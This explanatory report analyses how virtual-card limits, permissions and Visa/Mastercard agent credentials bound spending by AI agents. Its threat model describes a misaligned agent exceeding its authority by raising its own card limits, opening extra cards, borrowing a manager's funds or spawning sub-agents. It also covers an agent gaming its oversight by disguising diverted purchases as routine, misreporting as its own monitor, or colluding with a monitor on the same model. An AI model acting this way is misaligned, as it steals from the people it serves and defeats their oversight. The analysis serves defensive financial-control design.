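# Virtual cards and per-agent budgets as a bound on AI resource use

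## How does a virtual card limit what an AI agent can spend?

A virtual card is a payment card number that a bank or card company issues without a physical card, usually with its own spending limits. Businesses use virtual cards to pay suppliers, and Mastercard's *Accounts payable solutions* advertises spending limits and supplier restrictions for each one. By late 2026, several card companies were also issuing them to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the firms whose cards let agents pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies.

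An agent with a card can spend its owner's money without a person present at the purchase. The card's limits cap the loss if the agent makes a mistake, if a scammer deceives it, or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its principal (the person or company it acts for) did not give it and would not accept. How tightly the limits cap what a misaligned agent could divert is harder to judge than it seems, because the agent already has permission to spend.

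Suppose a company runs ten agents and gives each one a virtual card with a limit of $500 per purchase and $2,000 per month. The cards work only at sellers of software and cloud services. On paper, the ten agents together can spend at most $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year.

### One purchase, from checkout to capture

Suppose one of these agents buys a $400 software subscription. It enters its card number on the seller's checkout page, and the details go to the acquirer, the bank or processor that accepts card payments for the seller. The acquirer sends an authorization request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank or card programme behind the card. The network sets the rules, while the issuing bank approves the purchase and provides the funds, according to Stripe's *How credit card transaction processing works*. The issuer can approve the full amount,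 approve a smaller amount if the seller supports that, or decline with a reason, according to Increase, which provides card issuing to software developers.

Approval places a hold on the buyer's money but does not yet pay the seller. The seller claims the money later, in a step called capture. According to Worldpay, a large acquirer, capture comes after the hold and before the final exchange between banks, which consists of clearing and settlement. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) defines clearing as the transfer of information about the transaction and settlement as the transfer of the money. The process usually finishes a day or two after authorization. Spending rules act at authorization, so the amount they check can differ from the amount captured.

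Stripe, a payments company that also runs card programmes for other businesses, documents its side of an authorization closely enough to show where a rule can block the purchase. In Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, the company sets out this order:

1. Stripe checks that the balance funding the cards is large enough, that the card is active, and that the business's spending controls allow the purchase. If any of these fails, Stripe declines at once.
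2. If the business has set up a server to receive approval requests, Stripe sends it one and waits for an answer.
3. On approval, Stripe deducts the amount from the balance and holds it until the seller captures it, the seller cancels, or the hold expires. On a decline, it holds nothing.

The record includes a reason code for each outcome. For example, a purchase over the limit appears as a spending-controls decline, and an overdrawn balance appears as insufficient funds. A company can use these codes to see which rule stopped an agent and how often the agent ran into one.

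### The kinds of control

The simplest control caps the size of a single purchase. A velocity limit caps the number of purchases in a period or their total value, such as the example's $2,000 a month. A category lock allows or blocks purchases by merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code for the seller's type of business. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a lock that limits a travel-booking agent to airlines and hotels, so a restaurant's charge would fail.

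Limiting a card to a merchant category is a coarse control because it allows every seller with that category's code. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business can also allow or block whole countries, and customers in a private preview can block individual sellers by merchant ID.

A single-use card is a virtual card that stops working after its first approved purchase. Stripe lets a business set the number of payments after which a card is canceled automatically, and setting it to one gives a single-use card. Under the rules in Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, declined requests don't count as payments, and an approved authorization above $1 counts immediately. An approved authorization of $1 or less counts only if the seller captures it, because many sellers send tiny requests just to check whether a card is valid.

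Many businesses get these tools through a spend-management platform, a company that issues payment cards to businesses and enforces their spending rules. One such platform, Spendesk, closes a single-use card after the first authorization or settlement, or 15 days after the user opens the card details if no purchase follows. According to its help centre, a payment can fail even when the card's budget matches the price, probably because of a small test authorization on top of the real charge. Spendesk advises users to request a new card with a slightly higher budget. Because a limit set to the exact price blocks some legitimate purchases, people set limits above the price.

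### How a company writes a budget down

A spending limit at Stripe is a short record. Its `amount` field holds the maximum in the smallest unit of the currency, so that 50000 means $500. Its `interval` field holds the period, and an optional `categories` field narrows the limit to certain kinds of seller. A separate list, `allowed_categories`, does the work of the category lock. For each agent in the example the company could write:

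| Field | Value | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `amount` with `interval` "per_authorization" | 50000 | No single request above $500 |
| `amount` with `interval` "monthly" | 200000 | No more than $2,000 a month |
| `allowed_categories` | `computer_software_stores`, `computer_network_services`, `computer_programming` | Stripe declines requests from every other category |

Stripe's *The Card object* lists the category names, such as air-conditioning repair and wrecking yards. When two limits overlap, the stricter one applies.

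Small omissions in this record change the budget a great deal. A spending limit that names a category caps spending in that category without blocking the others, so a company that fills in `categories` but forgets `allowed_categories` hasn't restricted the card to those categories. If a company sets no spending limit, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day. Over a 30-day month, that allows $15,000 per card, or $150,000 for the ten agents in the example, against the $20,000 the company intended. Setting only the $500 purchase limit may allow even more spending. As Stripe words the rule, the daily default applies only when the company has set no limit of its own, so only the money in the balance would cap monthly spending. Stripe also caps any single authorization at $10,000 by default, though its support staff can lift both defaults.

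Stripe lets a business set a spending limit on a card or on a cardholder, and a cardholder's limit covers all of that cardholder's cards. A per-agent budget is the most one agent may spend in a set period across all its cards, so a cardholder limit fits better, provided each agent has its own cardholder record. If all ten agents' cards belonged to one cardholder, that limit would cap the group's total spending. The company could then set it at $10,000 a month, for example, while leaving each card's limit at $2,000.

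After these checks, the company receives an approval request and can apply its own rules. The request contains the amount, the seller's name, category, city and country, and any notes the company attached to the card when issuing it. In Stripe's sample, an agent tries to spend $99 at Acme Supplies, and the notes on its card identify the agent, the customer order it is working on, and the one seller it may use. The company's server can compare the request with the order and approve or decline it. Stripe suggests checking whether the seller fits the agent's task, the amount fits the task's budget, the agent has made unusually many attempts in a short time, and anything matches known patterns of fraud.

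The server has two seconds to answer, which is ample time for a program to look up an order but far too little for a person to read the request. People therefore have to make any judgements beforehand, in the rules or the order record. If no answer arrives in time, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting the business chose earlier, as described in Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*. If a business never sets up a server, Stripe sends no request and approves any purchase that passes its own checks, so the limits and the category lock are the business's only controls on spending.

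### An agent that already has permission

Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, distinguished assisted from delegated AI shopping in a speech to the Sibos payments conference in September 2026 (Daly, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, 2026). In assisted shopping, the agent searches and compares while the buyer controls the purchase. In delegated shopping, the buyer authorizes the agent to shop and pay on its own, perhaps with some constraints. Waller thought delegation could raise the risk of unintended purchases and called for more extensive guardrails around it.

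All ten agents in the example have delegated authority. A misaligned agent doesn't need to steal a card number, because the company has already issued it a card, so ordinary card security offers much less protection. Many fraud checks test whether the buyer has details that a thief would probably lack, such as the billing address and the three- or four-digit security code (CVC). An authorized agent has these details and passes. Stripe treats matching details, together with a low risk score, as a signal to approve, which is sensible for detecting thieves but doesn't help detect an authorized agent that diverts a payment.

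Fraud tools can still help. Stripe's risk scores also account for the chance of a dispute with the seller and for signs of card testing, which is a run of small or zero-value attempts to learn which card details work. A purchase from a seller with a bad history could well stand out. An agent that merely misreads its task will also sometimes make a purchase that looks absurd, and somebody will notice. But the agent chooses what to buy, and a misaligned agent capable of planning has reason to choose things that look like its normal work, at normal prices, from sellers in the permitted categories.

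Monitoring after the purchase has a similar weakness. Stripe suggests having an agent scan recent transactions and flag those in unexpected categories or well above the cardholder's historical average, then freeze the card while someone investigates. If an agent regularly buys $300 software, a run of unwanted purchases at that price would not be flagged by either test, and someone would have to know that the company did not want the software to catch them.

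### A monthly limit bounds a rate

The example's $2,000 limit is easy to read as the most one agent can lose. It is the most one agent can lose in a month. When the next month begins, the card can spend another $2,000, and this goes on until somebody stops it. The useful quantity is the exposure, the most that could be lost before someone notices and stops it:

exposure = agents × monthly limit × months before detection + whatever escapes the limit

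The last term covers spending that the limit doesn't block, such as a capture larger than the amount the issuer approved or a cloud bill that isn't charged to the card. With that term set to zero for now, the example works out as follows.

| Detection after | One agent | Ten agents | Fewest purchases by ten agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | $2,000 | $20,000 | 40 |
| Six months | $12,000 | $120,000 | 240 |
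| One year | $24,000 | $240,000 | 480 |

These figures are upper bounds that assume the agents divert every dollar. Agents that did so would make none of the purchases they were deployed to make, which should attract attention quickly. An agent that diverts less each month may go undetected for longer, so the two main factors in the formula are not independent. If each agent diverted $500 a month and spent the rest properly, the company would lose $5,000 a month, or $120,000 over two years, which equals the loss from complete diversion caught at six months.

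Whether to use the one-agent or ten-agent column depends on why the agent is misaligned. A fault in one agent's instructions might affect only that agent. If all ten run on the same model and the fault is in the model, the company should plan for all ten to be misaligned.

The $500 purchase limit forces the agents to spread the money over more transactions (the last column of the table), which gives a reviewer more chances to notice a problem. The purchase limit does not appear in the formula, and without a monthly limit it would not bound the rate.

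If a monthly limit resets on the first of each month, an agent can spend two months' limits within one month. An agent that goes wrong on 20 January and loses its card on 20 February can draw on both the January and February limits, for a total of $4,000. For the ten agents in the first row of the table, the total becomes $40,000. Each agent's maximum spending is its limit per budget period multiplied by the number of periods in which it can spend, including partial ones.

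A single-use card comes closer to bounding total spending, because its limit does not refill. A $500 single-use card permits only one authorization, of up to $500. But an agent that buys things every week needs a new card every week, so its total spending depends on how many cards it can obtain. The prefunded balance behind the cards can also cap the total. If the company put in $20,000 and never added more, Stripe would decline purchases once the money ran out, even if the monthly limits allowed them. Most companies would presumably top up the balance, since an empty one also stops the purchases they want.

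### Are existing controls enough?

Payment firms tend to see agents as a good fit for tools they already sell. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX argues that programmable controls like those used with virtual cards could solve one of the hardest problems with AI agents. The FR's *The commercial card's new role in agentic commerce* similarly argues that businesses want to delegate spending within established financial controls, and that commercial cards already rest on that idea. Waller's remarks lend this some support. Purchases between businesses often recur and follow rules about approved suppliers and budgets, which he said "create natural guidelines for agents".

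A card can arguably restrict an agent more tightly than an employee, who can ask for an exception after hitting a limit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* points out that an agent using Mercury's agent card has narrower autonomy than a human cardholder, because a person must create the card and the agent cannot raise its own limit. On this view, the card caps an otherwise open-ended risk at a known amount per month.

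An agent can stay within its card limit and still exceed its authority. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent takes a cheaper quote elsewhere, the purchase falls outside the approval even though it saves money. CPA Practice Advisor's *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend* says the difficulty is governing delegated authority. It lists what finance teams will want to know before they allow such spending: what the system can buy, on whose behalf, with what caps on amount and speed, with what approvals, and what justification it can produce if something goes wrong. A card limit settles only the caps and part of what the system can buy. Waller likewise sees the problem shifting from proving that a buyer may pay to proving that the agent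 has authority to pay for the buyer.

The payment firms are mainly concerned with how much an agent can spend, and their critics with whether the company wanted the purchase. Spending limits may be enough for a company that worries only about the size of the loss, as long as the limits hold and somebody checks the statements. The company can also use the approval request to block some unwanted purchases. If the company in the example knows that an agent should renew one subscription with one supplier for $400, its server can decline everything else. It cannot do this for an agent told to find whatever software a project needs, because nobody has specified the right seller or price. That agent is useful because it makes those choices, so only the category lock and the $2,000 limit restrict its purchases.

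## Who can create an agent's budget, and who can raise it?

The example's $2,000 monthly limit restrains an agent only if the agent can't raise it or open another card. Companies that sell agent cards in 2026 disagree about who should be able to do these things. Mercury allows only people to do them, while Ramp and Meow let an agent create cards under limits that people set at a higher level. Stripe leaves most of the decision to its customers.

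### The agent cards on sale in 2026

Mercury provides accounts and cards to businesses. Under the rules in Mercury's *Agent cards*, a person must create each agent card in the web or mobile app and set a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can fetch the card's number and security code whenever it needs to pay, but it can't raise the limit or unfreeze the card. Customers can't switch these protections off. They are also responsible for what their agents buy, and Mercury's process for stolen card details covers theft by outsiders, not misuse by the customer's own agent.

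A Mercury agent can create ordinary virtual cards through the company's API (application programming interface, the requests that one program can send to another). It can't read those cards' numbers, so it can't pay with them directly. This protection fails if a person copies an ordinary card's number into the agent's instructions. PYMNTS reports that Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers were already giving virtual cards to agents by hand before the agent card existed.

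According to *Agent Cards*, from the spend-management platform Ramp, an agent picks a fund, which is an allocation of company money with its own spending rules, and generates a single-use card at the moment of purchase. The card works at one seller, up to the requested amount, and expires after the first authorization or after 12 hours. Because the agent requests the amount, the card's cap protects the company more from an overcharging seller than from the agent. The fund restricts the agent, which can use only the funds open to its human user. Ramp doesn't yet support agent cards for subscriptions or metered AI bills, so the example's agents could make one-off purchases this way but couldn't keep a card on file with a seller for renewals.

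Meow offers business bank accounts that AI agents can operate. Agents can't create cards until the customer turns card issuance on (Arvanaghi, *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps*, 2026). After that, an agent can request a card and choose its monthly cap and permitted categories in the same request (Meow, *Corporate Cards for AI Agents*, 2026). Meow's typical case is a $5,000-a-month card for one software subscription. The customer's limits for each agent and for the whole account still apply.

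Meow gives the agent a reference to the new card, and the customer retrieves the actual number through a dashboard. This step also works as a check on new cards if a person does it for every card and asks why the agent wants the card.

On some Stripe accounts, an agent can create both cards and cardholders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside tools. The public list of functions in Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* includes functions for reading card and cardholder records, but none for creating them. An agent with a suitable API key could also create cards and cardholders by sending requests to Stripe directly.

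Corpay, a business-payments company, launched its Agent Card in July 2026. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* that approved agents create virtual cards within a company's existing card controls. The product also supports payments between machines in which no person starts each transaction, according to The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI driven payments*. Bacudo quotes two Corpay executives on control and governance, but neither explains who sets an agent's limit or who can raise it.

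Brex, another spend-management platform, was more cautious. The connection for AI assistants that it launched in April 2026 can look up cards, expenses and limits, but it can't create or change anything. However, Brex's *Team examples* shows that a program using the company's general API can create a virtual card with a spending limit if it has the "cards" permission. Merge, which connects AI agents to business software, uses this kind of access. One of the sample tasks in Merge's *Brex* is issuing a contractor a virtual card with a $2,000 monthly limit. An agent can therefore create cards through an outside connector, even though it can't through Brex's own.

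| Company | Who creates the card | Who sets its limit | What caps spending across cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | A person, in the app | A person, in the app | The combined limits of the agent cards that people created |
| Ramp | The agent, at each purchase | The agent, within the fund's rules | The funds open to the connected user |
| Meow | A person, or the agent if the customer allows it | Whoever creates the card | The agent's own limit and the account's daily ceiling |
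| Stripe | Any person or program with permission to write card records | The same person or program | Cardholder limits and the prefunded balance |
| Corpay | An approved agent | Unclear from the launch reports | The company's existing card controls |
| Brex | A person, or a program with the "cards" permission | Whoever creates the card | The combined limits of the cards |

### Keys and permissions

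A program identifies itself to a card company with an API key or access token, a secret string that it sends with each request. The key's permissions, also called scopes, determine what the program may do.

Anyone with an ordinary Stripe secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. For a restricted key, the customer chooses "none", "read" or "write" permission for each type of record. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends these keys especially for AI agents, with a separate key for each use. Stripe also scheduled its MCP server to stop accepting full-access keys in December 2026.

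Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists a single permission, `issuing_card_write`, for both creating and updating cards. An update can change a card's spending limits, and it can also freeze or unfreeze the card. If a company gives its agent a key with this permission so that it can open a single-use card for each purchase, the agent can also raise the limits on existing cards.

Suppose one of the example's agents has this permission and has spent its $2,000 by the 12th of the month. Stripe declines the next purchase. The agent can then raise the limit to $4,000 and try again, and Stripe will approve the purchase because it checks against the new limit. The agent could instead open a second card. Either way, the $2,000 budget no longer limits its spending, and the only remaining bounds are the prefunded balance and Stripe's $10,000 cap on a single authorization.

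Arvanaghi argues that a spending rule in an agent's instructions is "an honor system", because a confused or manipulated model can ignore it. He wants the payment provider's servers to enforce the rule instead. He is right, but server enforcement achieves little if the agent has permission to edit the rule. Meow addresses this by fixing each agent's permissions when it issues the access token, and Arvanaghi says the agent can't widen them later.

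Meow's permissions can also be narrower than Stripe's. Crawford (2026), in *The Permissions Model for Agentic Banking*, gives the example `issue:card[cap=2000,mcc=5734]`, which lets an agent issue cards for use at computer software stores, with a $2,000 cap. Meow checks each action against the current version of the permission, so a reduction takes effect at once. The example doesn't specify whether the $2,000 applies to each card or to all of the agent's cards combined. If it applies to each card, an agent can increase its total budget by issuing more cards, without breaking the rule.

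An agent needs only a card number to spend, so the company can give it one card's number and keep the key for issuing cards somewhere else. But at Mercury, the agent needs API access to fetch the number. If all ten agents in the example shared one access token, each could presumably fetch all ten numbers. The company's total limit would still be $20,000 a month, but a single agent could spend all of it.

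How long an agent keeps its access also varies. A login to Stripe's MCP server ends 14 days after the user authorizes it, even if the agent is still using it. Crawford describes a hard stop at seven days for Meow's agent sessions. A Ramp session that can make changes expires 24 hours after its last use, so a busy agent can keep it open indefinitely. A forced renewal gives someone a regular occasion to check what the agent has spent, so the company could notice a diversion sooner.

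### What five more cards would allow

Suppose each agent in the example has one card and can open five more. The new cards have the company's usual limit of $2,000 a month, except in the second row of the table, where the agent sets no limit and Stripe applies its default of $500 a day. The figures assume a 30-day month.

| What the limit covers | One agent with one card | One agent with six cards | Ten agents with six cards each |
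| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each card, $2,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| The original card, $2,000; new cards on Stripe's default | $2,000 | $77,000 | $770,000 |
| Each cardholder, $2,000, with one cardholder per agent | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Each agent, $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| The company, $20,000, plus $2,000 for each card | $2,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |

With limits only on cards, the company's monthly maximum rises from $20,000 to $120,000, and its yearly maximum from $240,000 to $1.44 million. If the new cards have only Stripe's default limit, the monthly maximum is $770,000, provided the prefunded balance is that large. The new cards also have no category lock unless the agent's request includes one or the company has set one on the cardholder. An agent can't get a new budget by replacing a card, because Stripe counts spending on the old card towards the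 replacement's limit.

The cardholder limit holds only if the agent can't change the cardholder's record or create another cardholder. Both actions require a separate permission, `issuing_cardholder_write`, which the company can withhold. However, an agent specifies the cardholder when it requests a card, and Stripe's list of permissions shows no way to restrict the card permission to one cardholder. An agent might therefore open a card under another agent's name. If every cardholder has a $2,000 limit, the company's $20,000 total still holds, but one agent could use up the others' shares. If the account also includes an employee with a $30,000 limit, the agent might be able to spend that money too.

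To enforce a per-agent limit, the provider must know which agent is spending. Meow identifies the agent by its access token. The period of the limit also matters. *Spend Controls for AI Agents* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes the per-agent cap as daily. To allow a $500 purchase, the company in the example would need a daily cap of at least $500, which permits $15,000 in a 30-day month. That is more than the $12,000 available on six cards, so the daily cap wouldn't reduce the monthly total. A daily cap of $67 would limit spending to about $2,000 a month, but it would block a $400 subscription.

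Arvanaghi's sample configuration matches the card in the running example, and he puts the total exposure at $2,000 a month. That figure holds for spending that the card controls catch, because his configuration gives the agent one card and nothing else. If the customer later lets the agent issue cards, the $2,000 becomes a limit on each card rather than on the total.

A company-wide limit caps total spending but doesn't control how agents divide it. If one agent spends $12,000 in a month, the other nine have $8,000 left between them. Some of them would probably have purchases declined, which might lead somebody to investigate sooner.

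At Mercury, an agent can't multiply its own budget, but a person can do it by accident. Mercury sets limits on individual cards, so giving an agent a second $2,000 card doubles its monthly maximum. At Ramp, extra cards don't raise the maximum if they all draw on one fund with a $2,000 monthly limit.

### Access borrowed from a manager

Ramp's protection depends on which funds the agent can access. Under Ramp's *Payments*, an agent without its own identity can act as the user who connected it, with that user's cards, funds and permissions.

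Suppose a manager has monthly funds of $2,000 for software, $10,000 for travel and $25,000 for marketing, and connects an agent to buy software. The agent can spend up to $37,000 a month, subject to any approvals the funds require, and can buy from travel and advertising vendors that the company meant to exclude. If the manager connects ten agents, they share the same $37,000. If ten managers with separate funds of the same size each connect one agent, the agents can together spend up to $370,000.

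An agent connected through a person's account can inherit that person's power to approve spending as well as to spend. Ramp's *Finance for teams that run on agents* lists ready-made instruction sets for agents, including one for approving pending transactions, bills and purchase requests and another for locking and unlocking cards. An agent connected as a manager might therefore approve another agent's request. Ramp also offers business-owned identities, so that an agent doesn't have to use one person's access, but the business still has to decide which funds each identity can use.

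Some of the money may sit outside the funds. Ramp is testing purchases through x402, a method for software to pay online when a seller's system responds to a request by requiring payment. These purchases draw on a separate wallet, and Ramp warns that card and fund controls may not apply to it. If the example's company put $5,000 in such a wallet, its maximum loss would rise by $5,000.

Outside connectors may need even more powerful logins. Redpanda's *Ramp Managed MCP Server* describes a connector with tools for creating cards and for creating and updating spending limits. Ramp typically lets only administrators and business owners authorize this kind of application, so the agent works with a senior person's access. Redpanda advises customers to drop the write permissions if the agent only needs to read. It also warns that the card and limit tools rely on functions missing from Ramp's current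 API reference, so they may not work.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent with a large task may start other agents, often called sub-agents, to do parts of it. If each sub-agent gets its own $2,000 monthly limit, an agent that starts five of them forms a group of six that can spend $12,000 a month, the same as one agent with five extra cards. A per-agent limit can't prevent this because it doesn't cap the group's total.

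The sub-agents could use the parent's access token instead. They would then share its $2,000, but the provider's records would list every purchase as the parent's, and an investigator would have to work out from other logs which sub-agent made it. It would be better to give each sub-agent its own identity and take its budget out of the parent's. A parent with $2,000 could then pass on $500 and keep $1,500. The payment provider would need to know which agent started which. Crawford describes formal records of agent lineage as the next step for Meow, which already keeps agents that prepare payments separate from those that approve them.

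### Agents that manage their own limits

Some companies encourage customers to have an agent watch a budget. Stripe suggests that agents track spending against a card's limit and, before the money runs out, alert the cardholder, request an increase or block new purchases. With these actions, someone else still decides whether to raise the limit. But Stripe also suggests that the program can notify the cardholder "or adjust the limit" when spending crosses a threshold, such as 80% of the limit. Its sample code lowers the limit from $500 to $400 a month, but the same command with a larger number would raise it.

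Lowering a limit is much safer than raising one, since the worst result of a mistaken reduction is a blocked purchase. Stripe's permissions don't separate lowering a limit or freezing a card from raising a limit, so an agent with a key that lets it freeze a suspicious card can also raise that card's limit. If a company gives a monitoring agent this key to stop misuse, that agent could misuse the cards itself.

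An agent that monitors itself is also unreliable, because it can knowingly describe an unwanted purchase as routine. A separate monitoring agent is better, but if both run on the same misaligned model, the company can't assume that the monitor will report the problem.

Chief financial officers seem wary of letting AI control budgets. In a survey that PYMNTS published, 52% said they would let autonomous AI recommend changes to payment timing or to the company's available cash, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

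### Separation of duties

Accountants have long dealt with this problem through separation of duties. No single person should be able to request a payment, approve it and record it, because a dishonest person could then steal money and hide the theft. For agent cards, the main division is between using a budget and setting it. Someone who does neither should review the purchases.

Crawford says that Meow assigns preparing and approving actions to different classes of identity, so an automated agent can't approve its own actions. Customers can also require a second authorized user to approve operations above a set amount. These rules stop one agent from acting alone. They offer less protection against two agents that share a fault, so at least one of the roles should belong to a person or to a simple program with fixed rules.

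Crawford lists five threats that Meow's permissions are meant to counter. Four involve malicious instructions, stolen credentials or attempts to reach another customer's account. The fifth is a legitimate agent that makes an honest mistake within its permissions. The list omits a misaligned agent that deliberately misuses its permissions. The caps would still limit that agent's spending. But Crawford's remedy for honest mistakes relies on the audit log and on disputing or recovering the payment afterwards, which requires somebody to notice that the payment was wrong.

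Separation takes time. If a person had to create a single-use card for every purchase, the example's ten agents would need at least 40 cards a month to spend their full $20,000. At three minutes each, that is two hours of work. If the average purchase were $100, they would need 200 cards, or ten hours of work. Waiting for a person may matter more than the labour. Meow's approval requests time out after five minutes by default, so when an agent works overnight, often nobody will answer in time. For agents that act through a user's login, Stripe requires a person to confirm refunds and some transfers, and leaves those requests open for 24 hours. After approving one, the person also has to tell the agent to try again.

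The company can avoid most of this delay by having people set the total and letting software divide it. Ramp's funds work this way if the agent can reach only the fund meant for it. With Stripe, the company could write a small program that holds the issuing key. An agent would request a card from the program, which would create one if the amount fit within the rest of the agent's $2,000. Only a person could change the $2,000 limit. Raising a limit would take minutes or hours, but this should rarely be needed, and ordinary purchases would continue in the meantime.

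Stripe's approval requests give the company a second safeguard. Its server could keep its own list of the cards the program created and decline purchases on any others. An agent that opened five more cards could not spend with them, and the company would learn from the declined attempts that an agent had found a way to issue cards.

Both measures fail if the agent can edit the budget program or read its key. This is a concern for agents that write software, since the budget program may be among the files they work on. Ramp similarly warns customers to treat the file that stores an agent's login as a credential and never save it with their source code. The company in the example would need to keep the issuing key and the budget program on a system that none of its ten agents can change.

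## What do Visa's and Mastercard's agent credentials add?

An ordinary card number doesn't show which agent is using it or what the agent's owner asked it to buy. Visa and Mastercard are trying to supply that information through their programmes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. In each, the network issues an agent credential, a stand-in for a card number, to one agent under its owner's instructions. With either programme, the company in the example could authorize its agent to spend up to $500 at one named software reseller by Friday, which is a much narrower limit than a category lock.

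Both networks designed these programmes mainly for consumers. A business would need an employee to act as the cardholder and approve instructions. It would also have to confirm that its virtual cards qualify, because Visa accepts only credit, debit and prepaid cards that work with its token service.

### From enrolment to payment

The cardholder first enrols a card. The card stays pending until the cardholder verifies their identity, according to the *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns. The cardholder also creates a passkey, a login key that stays on a phone or computer. Visa then replaces the card number with a token that only the enrolled agent is supposed to use.

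The agent's provider must register with Visa too. When the agent requests a payment credential, Visa checks the agent's digital signature against a registry of approved agents. Visa usually gives each provider one identifier, as "a single branded agent". If all ten agents in the example run on the same provider's product, they may appear to Visa as one agent, and the company would need the provider's records to find out which one made a purchase.

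Next, the cardholder gives an instruction and confirms it with the passkey. In Cybersource's version, the record must include an amount above which to decline, an expiry time and a description. The preferred seller and the quantity are optional. An agent can request a change to the amount or the expiry, but it must state how and when the user was verified. However, Cybersource lists the passkey data itself as optional. If Visa accepted a change without that data, it would be relying on the agent's platform to report the approval honestly.

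When the agent is ready to buy, it requests a credential for a specific amount and seller. Visa compares this request with the instruction. The agent then types the credential into the seller's ordinary checkout form, and the seller's acquirer sends an authorization request, which Visa compares with the credential request. According to a Visa executive in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, the purchase goes on to the issuing bank only if everything matches.

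Mastercard's process is broadly similar. According to Eco, a stablecoin company that publishes guides to agent payments, a cardholder enrols a card and sets a spending limit, permitted seller categories and an expiry date. Mastercard ties a token to those rules and checks them before it approves a purchase. In another guide, Eco gives the example of a session limited to $200, two hours and clothing shops, which the cardholder can end from their bank's app.

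### Who enforces each rule

| Rule | Who checks it | What happens on a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is registered | The network | The agent gets no credential or can't pay |
| The cardholder approved the instruction | The network and the agent's platform | The credential request fails |
| The amount and time are within the instruction | The network | The network withholds the credential or declines the purchase |
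| The seller is the one approved | The network, if the instruction names a seller | The same |
| The purchase is within the card's own limits | The issuer | The issuer declines |
| The website visitor is an approved agent | The seller or its web provider | The seller can block the visitor |
| The product suits the owner's purpose | Nobody, unless the instruction specifies the product | The purchase goes through |

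Basis Theory's *Credentials* shows how the check on approval works. The company stores card data for other businesses and connects agents to both networks. Under its rules, a request for a credential returns an error if the instruction is pending or cancelled, or if the network hasn't confirmed the cardholder's approval.

The seller check is weaker when the customer doesn't name a seller. Crossmint, another company that connects agents to both networks, lets customers leave the seller blank so that the agent can choose one later, according to its *Approve an Order Intent*. The agent then names a seller in each credential request, and the network can confirm only that the agent paid the seller it named.

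Even when the instruction names a seller, the network has to match that seller to the one in the authorization request. The agent identifies a seller by its name and website, while the acquirer uses its own merchant identifiers. Visa lists a way to link these identifiers among the supporting services its system needs. Without a reliable link, Visa would have to decline some legitimate purchases or tolerate some mismatches.

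Sellers can separately check an agent's identity. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a way for them to tell approved agents from other bots. Mastercard recommends a similar check at the content delivery network, the service that delivers a shop's web pages, so that the shop doesn't need new code. These checks protect sellers from unknown bots, but a misaligned agent from a registered provider would pass them.

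A credential can also leak from the agent that requested it. Basis Theory tells developers to treat its card details as a bearer credential, meaning anyone who has them may be able to pay with them. The limits on amount and seller would still make a stolen credential much less useful than a stolen card number.

When neither network can supply a credential, Crossmint can offer an encrypted copy of the saved card instead. The networks don't enforce the instruction's limits on amount or seller for that card, and Crossmint tells developers who use it in their own checkout to enforce the limits themselves. If the example's agents all fell back to a corporate card with a $30,000 monthly limit, their combined maximum would rise from $20,000 to $30,000 a month. If each agent had enrolled its own $2,000 virtual card, it would stay at $20,000. The company should therefore keep the issuer's limits even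 if it adopts agent credentials.

### Signed mandates

A signed mandate is a record of what the user approved, with a digital signature that lets other companies detect later changes. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open mandate states the limits on what an agent may do, and a closed mandate authorizes one final purchase.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the size, number and frequency of payments, on total spending, and on which sellers the agent can pay. The company in the example could write a mandate for each agent that allows up to $500 per purchase and $2,000 in total, at five named software sellers. Before each payment, the verifier adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under the mandate, and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget.

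The AP2 budget therefore doesn't refill each month as a card limit does. If the company signed one $2,000 mandate per agent and never renewed any, the ten agents could spend $20,000 in total, compared with $240,000 a year on their cards. An agent with regular work would need new mandates, so over time the budget would again limit the rate of spending rather than the total, though someone would have to approve each renewal.

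This works only if somebody keeps a running total. Under AP2, the credential provider, the network and the seller's payment processor verify the payment mandate. A processor that serves one of the five sellers wouldn't necessarily see purchases at the other four, so the credential provider or the network would have to keep the total.

AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one sample uses 100.50. The sample budget is 1000.00, and the documentation doesn't specify whether this is in dollars or cents. If the company wrote 200000 to mean $2,000 and the verifier read it as dollars, each agent's budget would be $200,000, though the card's $2,000 limit would still apply.

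Mastercard's format, described in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), follows the same idea. Fintech News Singapore reports that Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2. For a purchase that an agent makes on its own, it has three layers:

1. The credential provider, such as a bank, signs a record that links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
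2. The user signs the limits and names the agent's key. This record lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the seller. These last about five minutes.

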